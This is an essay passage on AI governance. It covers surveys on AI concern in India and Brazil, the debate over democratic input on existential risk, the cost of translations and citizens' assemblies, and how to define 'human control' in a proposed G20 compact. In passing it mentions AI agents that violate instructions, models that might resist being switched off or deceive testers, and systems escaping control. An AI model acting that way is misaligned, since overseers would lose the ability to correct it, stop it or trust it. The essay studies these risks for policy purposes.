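A minister in Delhi could not justify India's rejecting strict international rules just by citing the survey result that only 19% of Indians are mainly concerned about AI. That argument depends on several premises, and the survey supports few of them.

One condition is that the respondents had in mind the danger that the rules address. The 19% comes from a question about AI in daily life. If the proposed rules concern systems that might escape human control, the minister is using an answer to a different question.

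For the argument to hold, the sample must also represent Indians and the government must act for them. Face-to-face interviews help somewhat to make the sample representative. Whether a government acts for its people depends on its elections, courts and press, which a poll on AI doesn't measure.

People who aren't worried about AI can still want rules for it. Most people never worry about lifts, partly because lifts are inspected, and they would object if the government abolished the inspections. India had the lowest support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, but its average was still above the neutral point of 4. China, whose people are among the most excited about AI, had the highest. Individuals who saw AI as a high risk did support regulation more, but worry doesn't explain how the countries ranked.

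Finally, the minister has to assume that public worry is a good measure of danger. But public calm about AI is not evidence that it is safe, and assessing the danger takes technical expertise. Experts have a better claim to judge how likely a disaster is than to judge what people should give up to avoid it, so they can't make that second decision for the public.

Even if every premise held, India's consent would cover only risks to Indians. A system that a company in Bengaluru could not stop might also do damage in Nepal.

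The finding that 48% of Brazilians are mainly concerned about AI also doesn't mean Brazil must accept strict rules. A Brazilian who fears for her job gains little from a treaty on loss of control, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by governments. The worry might also exceed the danger, or come partly from how interviewers described AI, as may have happened in the World Risk Poll.

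Campaigners on either side can be tempted to interpret these polls in whichever way suits them. Anyone who dismisses low concern about AI in India as ignorance can't treat worry in Brazil as a mandate without showing that Brazilians understood the question better. Surveys can be compared across languages only to a limited extent, so these polls can't settle which international agreements a country should sign. A fairer use is to decide what to explain and what to ask next.

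### Should the public decide about existential risk?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that decisions about existential risk need democratic input. Both worked at existential risk research institutes, at Oxford and Cambridge, so the criticism came from inside the field. They object that the field's most influential ideas combine utilitarianism, transhumanism and a strong priority for the far future, a combination few people accept. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, for example, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

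Cremer and Kemp argue for democracy first on grounds of fairness, since everyone's future is at stake. They also argue that diverse groups reason better and that voters restrain extreme measures. Governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war, for instance, left the US president able to order an attack alone. A government that feared extinction from AI might justify constant surveillance in the same way. Cremer and Kemp therefore want policy proposals to go through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens.

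The claim about reasoning rests partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. Their model assumes that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. That may be true when people are looking for ways a system could fail, but not when they disagree about which future is worth having, which is the disagreement Cremer and Kemp emphasise. For questions of value, the case therefore has to rest mainly on the argument from fairness.

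The 2026 survey partly supports the claim about restraint. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. If only such people make the rules, the rules may well be looser than the public would like.

Where elections are free, there is a good argument that states already represent their publics through ordinary diplomacy. An Indonesian diplomat answers to an elected government, while nobody can vote out five Indonesians whom an organiser picked by lottery. But many governments do not face free elections. The classification that Lundgren and Tallberg use lists China as a closed autocracy and India as an electoral autocracy.

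Even in a democracy, a government's AI policy can differ from what voters want, because they choose governments for many reasons. American respondents preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg describe US policy as favouring innovation and leaving much to the market. The US vote against the Panel, however, did not obviously defy Americans, because they had no clear preference between national and international rules.

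Objections about expertise and speed are harder to answer. Few citizens can judge whether a particular model would resist being switched off, and a government that learns of a dangerous system can't wait months for an assembly to meet. Cremer and Kemp's procedure would be reckless in an emergency. It is less of a burden for lasting rules, which take a long time to make anyway. The UN agreed to set up a panel in September 2024, and the preliminary report came 22 months later. A citizens' assembly could have met several times in that period. Emergency powers could also lapse after a few months unless a parliament renewed them.

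People also can't wait for a settled vocabulary before they give or refuse consent. Swahili may not have an agreed term for "loss of control" for years, but Tanzanians can have opinions about it without one. Governments therefore have a good reason not to delay decisions, but they still have to explain them.

Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study extinction separately from the question of which futures would count as ruined. They made the proposal for other reasons, but it would also help translators. Extinction is fairly easy to describe in any language, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. "The loss of humanity's potential" is hard to translate because its meaning depends on what people value. An assembly could discuss the two on different days.

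### What the remedies cost

Translated summaries are the cheapest remedy. The Panel's executive summary has fewer than 2,000 words. At an assumed rate of 20 US cents a word, a professional translation would cost less than $400 per language. Versions in Hindi, Indonesian and Swahili, with a second translator to check each, should cost less than $2,500 altogether.

Machine translation would be even cheaper, but it needs a human check. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Software can fail in English too. An automatic transcript of a General Assembly briefing on the Panel in June, published by the United Nations (2026), opens with "I'm sorry" and "It's okay" repeatedly, apparently before the meeting began.

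The case for summaries is mostly common sense, since people can't comment on a text they can't read. But publishing a summary doesn't mean anyone will read it, just as people ignored Tanzania's official word for "decoder" even though it was in print. Part of the budget should therefore go to radio.

Agreed glossaries should come before the summaries, or each translator will choose different words. Compiling them takes more time than money. Nyabola's team spent a year on 52 Swahili terms, but the Panel would need only ten or so to start. The US-Chinese glossaries show that compiling a glossary can expose hidden disagreements, although nobody has shown that it prevents misunderstandings.

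Citizens' assemblies are much more expensive than polls. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 a member. But a pollster has only a minute to describe AI, while an assembly can spend a morning discussing what "control" means and let members question experts who disagree.

The evidence for assemblies comes mainly from other subjects. Cremer and Kemp point out that climate assemblies have recommended far-reaching policies, and that people often become more concerned and readier to act after deliberating. But greater concern doesn't prove that the members reasoned well. The people who write and translate the briefing also have a lot of influence, and governments can ignore the result.

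A global assembly would also have to pay for interpreters. One precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed the climate online. An AI assembly of 100 people in proportion to population would have about 18 Indians, three or four Indonesians and four Americans. The Panel has one Indian, no Indonesians and two Americans. The assembly would be a better guide than the Panel to what people want, but it could not replace the Panel because it would be much worse at judging whether a model can deceive its testers.

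Online deliberation can include thousands of people for far less per person. On the platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software identifies groups who vote alike and statements that all groups support. Taiwan used it in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, and its government drew on the results. However, that discussion took place in one country. A global version would need software to translate every statement, and a mistranslation could look like a disagreement between nations. It would also leave out people without reliable internet access.

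A short glossary and checked summaries are a sensible first step, because assemblies and online deliberations would need both. A trial assembly in one country, such as Kenya or Indonesia, could then show whether the larger expense is worthwhile.

### What the Manchester Compact would have to define

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

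The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It can move faster than the UN, but most governments have no seat of their own. Translation would matter even in this small group, because its members include India, Indonesia and the African Union, which made Swahili a working language in 2022.

| Wording | What negotiators would have to settle | How a translation could mislead |
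|---|---|---|
| "humans" | the user, the company, a government or humanity as a whole | the word is easy to translate, so nobody may notice the question |
| "control" | whether people must be able to direct, correct and stop a system, or only one of these | Swahili *udhibiti* can mean regulation or censorship, and French *contrôle* an inspection |
| "oversight" | whether people approve each decision or only monitor the system | a Zulu term for "human-in-the-loop" came back as a human-machine interaction |
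| "incidents" | whether a system that misbehaves but stops on command counts | under a Chinese expert definition, 失控 (*shīkòng*, "loss of control") includes it |
| "independent checks" | independent of companies, of governments or of both, and checks for what | Hindi सुरक्षा (*surakṣā*) doesn't show whether inspectors test safety or security |

The word "always" may cause the most trouble. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and some already violate them. Read strictly, the promise would be broken by any country whose companies run such agents as soon as it signed, but if control is a matter of degree, almost any country could claim to comply. Negotiators could avoid both problems with a narrower promise, such as that nobody will release a system above a certain capability level until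 independent testers have repeatedly managed to stop it.

The word "humans" is almost as difficult. When only a foreign company can correct a system that Kenyans depend on, the system is under human control even though no one in Kenya controls it. A Kenyan minister might reasonably have thought the Compact would change this.

The signatories would also have to decide which language versions are authoritative. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, versions that the parties have authenticated are equally authoritative unless the treaty provides otherwise. If they differ and ordinary interpretation doesn't resolve the difference, lawyers look for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. A political declaration would not fall under this rule, but governments could still cite different versions against each other, as they could with the New Delhi declaration.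 Making only the English text authoritative would prevent that, but Indian voters who read the Hindi version would then be debating a text with no official standing.

Britain can consult more widely before the wording is final. The UN Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, during the British presidency, and every member state may attend. Britain could publish a draft some weeks earlier in the main languages of the G20's members, along with Swahili, and ask delegates to apply it to the same ten imaginary incidents. If the Indonesian and French delegates disagreed about which incidents broke the Compact, the drafters could still change the English.
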